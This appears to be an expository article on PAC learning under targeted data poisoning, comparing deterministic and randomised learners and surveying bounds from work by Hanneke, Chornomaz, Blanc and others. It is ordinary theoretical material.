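For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues take d points that H shatters and give all but one of them probability η/2 each. Each of these low-probability points appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average, so with probability at least 1/2 it appears no more than ηn times. The adversary can then relabel every copy of the point, which leaves the learner with no evidence about its true label. The risk is at least dη/32, as long as that is below 1 per cent. A random guess is still wrong half the time, so in the realisable setting randomness can improve the risk by at most a constant factor.

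For halfspaces, a deterministic learner can also be proper. Halfspaces have a finite projection number, so the learner can replace the vote with a single halfspace, though this raises the risk bound to 20ηd³.

### Coin tosses that defeat every deterministic learner

In the agnostic setting, problems can arise even with a single input. Suppose every example has the same input x, each label is decided by a fair coin toss, and H contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Both hypotheses have an error of 1/2, and without poisoning no learner can do better.

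Under poisoning, a learner that predicts the majority label has an error of essentially 1, while the optimum is 1/2. Among 1,000,000 labels, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 500, but an adversary with η = 0.01 can change 10,000 labels. The adversary can therefore almost always make the majority label differ from the test label.

Changing the cut-off does not remove the problem. If the learner predicts 1 when more than 60 per cent of the labels are 1s, the adversary chooses a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.6. Hanneke and colleagues extend this argument to every deterministic learner.

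Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on clean tosses of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p. If the learner predicts 1 when every label is 0, it always errs at p = 0, where the optimal error is 0, and if it predicts 0 when every label is 1, it likewise always errs at p = 1. Otherwise α(p) goes continuously from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so it equals 1/2 for some probability q.

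The adversary chooses the coin with probability q, for which half of all samples, weighted by probability, lead to each prediction. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that nearly every sample is close to both halves. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the adversary can get the prediction it wants by changing at most √(n·ln(2n)) labels. For n = 1,000,000 that is about 3,800 labels, or 0.38 per cent of the sample. The learner's error is therefore close to 1, although the optimal error is at most 1/2.

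The theorem gives a lower bound of twice the optimum plus a term of order η, so no deterministic learner can guarantee that its risk always approaches the optimum as η shrinks. Deterministic learners can still be useful when the optimum is low, because partition and vote achieves a risk of at most a constant times the optimum plus a term of order dη. That guarantee is empty when the optimum is near 1/2. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a randomised learner could do better.

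### A prediction that changes gradually

A deterministic rule fails because its prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, and the adversary can choose a coin that puts the sample there. A randomised rule can avoid the jump. Let s be the share of 1s in the sample, and let the learner predict 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a window of width w centred on s = 1/2.

This rule increases error in two ways, which are easiest to calculate for a very large sample. Suppose the coin lands on 1 with probability 1/2 + u, where u is between 0 and w/2. On clean data, the learner predicts 0 with probability 1/2 − u/w, and each such prediction raises its error by 2u. The expected increase in error from randomising is therefore 2u(1/2 − u/w), which reaches its maximum of w/8 at u = w/4.

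The adversary can move s by at most η, so it can change the probability of predicting 1 by at most η/w. It lowers that probability when the test label is 1 and raises it when the test label is 0. Together the two costs give

excess error ≤ w/8 + η/w.

The table shows the bound for η = 0.01.

| Width w | Cost of hesitating, w/8 | Cost of poisoning, η/w | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
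| 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| 0.28 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.135 |

The best width is √(8η), about 0.28, and the excess is then at most √(η/2), about 0.07. On the fair coin itself, the learner's error is about 0.535, compared with 1 for the majority rule. Because the excess grows in proportion to √η, an adversary with a hundredth of the budget can still cause a tenth of the excess.

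### A randomised learner for every VC class

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) answers the open question for all classes of finite VC dimension d. The lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

For one coin, the learner could also take the majority label in a random subsample of about 1/η examples. At η = 0.01, such a subsample of 100 labels contains one false label on average, which seldom changes the majority. For a general class, however, a single false example in a small subsample may completely change what an ordinary PAC learner returns. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore use the subsample only to make H finite:

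1. Split the sample into two halves, and draw about √(d/(4η)) examples at random from the first half.
2. For each way that H can label these points, keep one hypothesis that labels them that way. Let m be the number kept.
3. Compute the error L(h) of each kept hypothesis h on the second half.
4. Draw one hypothesis with probability proportional to e^(−t·L(h)), where t = √(ln(m)/η), and use it to label the test input.

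The subsample is small enough that the adversary is unlikely to have changed any of it. With d = 1 and η = 0.0001, it has 50 examples, and the chance that any of them is corrupted is at most 1 per cent, even if the adversary makes all its changes in the first half. The subsample is also large enough that hypotheses which agree on it seldom disagree elsewhere. Keeping only one from each group of agreeing hypotheses therefore raises the lowest error by only about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

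Step 4 makes the prediction change gradually. Replacing a fraction η of the examples changes each L(h) by at most η, so the probability of drawing any given hypothesis changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A small t makes the draw stable but gives poor hypotheses too much weight, so the average training error of the draw can exceed the lowest by ln(m)/t. The chosen t balances the two, as the best window width does for one coin. The method comes from differential privacy, where the output must not depend much on any one person's record.

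When the only hypotheses are "always 0" and "always 1", step 4 predicts 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t(2s − 1))), a smooth version of the window. At η = 0.01, t is about 8.3 and the excess error on a large sample is at most about 0.075, nearly as low as the best window's.

For general classes, the proved bound is

excess error ≤ 36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), for η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η.

This falls below 1/2 only when dη is less than about one in a million, so the theorem establishes the rate but guarantees little at realistic budgets. Chornomaz and colleagues also do not consider computing time, and the number of hypotheses the learner must keep can grow exponentially with d.

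### Why the excess cannot be smaller

This example shows why even a randomised learner must lose something of order √η on some coin. Suppose η = 0.01, the sample is very large, and the coins land on 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the learner's excess error on clean data is below 0.05 for both the 0.4 coin and the 0.6 coin, it predicts 1 with probability at most 0.25 for the 0.4 coin and at least 0.75 for the 0.6 coin.

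The interval contains ten steps of length 0.02, so the probability of predicting 1 must rise by at least 0.05 over at least one step. The adversary chooses the coin in the middle of that step. It makes the data look like the lower end when the test label is 1 and like the upper end when the test label is 0. The learner's excess is then at least half the rise, so no rule can guarantee an excess below about 0.025.

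For a class of VC dimension d, the adversary uses d shattered points as separate coins, each accounting for a fraction 1/d of the data. The adversary can falsify a fraction dη of the target coin's labels by concentrating its changes on that coin, which raises the excess from order √η to order √(dη). It has to draw the coins' probabilities independently at random, or the learner might infer one from the others. This gives a lower bound of √(dη)/36 for large enough samples.

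Lower bounds of this kind usually allow a different hard distribution for each sample size. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner, there is a single distribution on which the excess is at least of order √(dη) for infinitely many sample sizes. Collecting more data from the same source therefore does not reliably bring the excess below this order.

### When the adversary sees the random bits

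In the definition above, the random bits are private, so the adversary poisons the data without seeing the bits. If the bits are public, the adversary sees them before poisoning the data. At test time, seeing the random draw can turn a harmless adversary into one that always succeeds. For poisoning, however, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that for every learner with private bits, there is another whose risk with public bits is no higher.

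Let p(S′, x) be the probability that the original learner predicts 1 at x after training on S′. The new learner draws a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r ≤ p(S′, x). Knowing r does not help the adversary choose a sample, because its best choice is always the one with the lowest p(S′, x) if the true label is 1, or the highest if the true label is 0.

The adversary must not know the learner's random choices when it changes the data. Suppose the learner predicts by majority vote in a random subsample of 100 examples out of 1,000,000, and the adversary can change 10,000 examples. If the adversary knew which 100 the learner would use, it could replace them all and control the prediction.

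Randomness helps even when r is public, because the adversary has to choose the data distribution before the learner draws r. Fixing r makes the learner deterministic, and every deterministic learner can fail, but the adversary cannot choose the distribution to suit r. In the coin example, drawing r places a cut-off at random in the window. With w = 0.28, the cut-off falls within 0.01 of a fair coin's share of 1s with probability 0.07, and the adversary then always wins. Otherwise the error is 1/2, so the average error is about 0.535, the same as with private bits.

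If the adversary knew before choosing the coin that the cut-off would be 0.55, it would choose a coin with probability 0.55 and win almost every time. A learner can therefore reveal its seed once the distribution is fixed, but a seed that is public from the start does not protect against an adversary that can still influence the distribution.

Chornomaz and colleagues describe the conversion to public bits as efficient, but their proof uses the exact value of p(S′, x). Estimating it from repeated runs would require more random bits, which the adversary would also see, and the proof does not cover that case.

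### Why the earlier ways of removing randomness fail

With two labels and perturbed test inputs, the threshold theorem guarantees a deterministic cut-off that matches any random classifier on a given distribution. Each coin also has a good cut-off. For the fair coin with η = 0.01, any cut-off well outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51 gives the optimal error of 1/2.

Each distribution has a cut-off that works, but the learner must find it from the sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner chooses its cut-off on held-out clean examples, but here the adversary may have poisoned the held-out examples too. A procedure that deterministically chooses a cut-off from the sample and then predicts is itself a deterministic learner, so the coin argument shows that it fails for some distribution.

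Majority voting fails for a different reason. Its risk can be twice the randomised risk. This is not a problem in Montasser's analysis of bagging, because the randomised risk there approaches zero as the sample grows. With a fair coin, the randomised risk is at least 1/2, so the upper bound on the vote's risk is at least 1, which is uninformative because risk never exceeds 1.

A vote over the random bits of the window rule predicts 1 exactly when s exceeds 1/2. This is the original majority rule, which has an error of 1 where the randomised rule has 0.535. A vote over seeds fixed in advance is also deterministic, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too.

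### Untargeted poisoning and other work from 2026

Randomness matters less if the adversary does not know the test input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines the lowest achievable error for several such adversaries. Here the true labels come from a function in H, and error is the learner's disagreement with that function. The table omits terms that vanish as the sample grows.

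| What the adversary can do | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each example freely with probability η | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) |
| See the sample, then replace a fraction η of it | 2η | 3η/2 |
| See the sample, then change a fraction η of the labels | 2η | η |

To see where the gain comes from, suppose two candidate functions differ only at one input, which has probability 2η. By changing half of that input's labels, the adversary can make them look like fair coin tosses whichever function is true. A deterministic classifier must choose one label there and may err with probability 2η, while a fair random guess errs with probability only η. Blanc also proves that a deterministic classifier can have nearly the same error as a randomised one if no single input has a high probability. Randomness at most halves the error in these models,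 but against a targeted adversary, agnostic learning is sometimes possible only with it.

An adversary can attack a learner without using false labels. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Avrim Blum and colleagues on clean-label poisoning, in which an adversary who knows the test input adds any number of correctly labelled examples. Under this attack, even halfspaces in the plane are not robustly learnable unless a margin separates the two labels. The bound of order d³η for halfspaces does not apply, because it assumes a limit on how many examples the adversary can change.

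Correctly labelled additions can increase a learner's error even when the adversary does not know the test input. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, show that such additions can force the one-inclusion graph algorithm to an error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1. The guarantee for partition and vote, which uses the same algorithm, still holds because its proof already assumes that every block with a changed example votes wrongly.

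Larsen and colleagues also prove that an adversary who adds a constant number of correctly labelled examples can raise the error of the known optimal voting methods, including bagging, from order d/n to order d·log(n/d)/n. The error of ordinary empirical risk minimisation stays at order d·log(n/d)/n however many such examples the adversary adds. The linear bounds for robust bagging assume that the training examples are independent, so they do not cover an adversary who perturbs both the training data and the test input.
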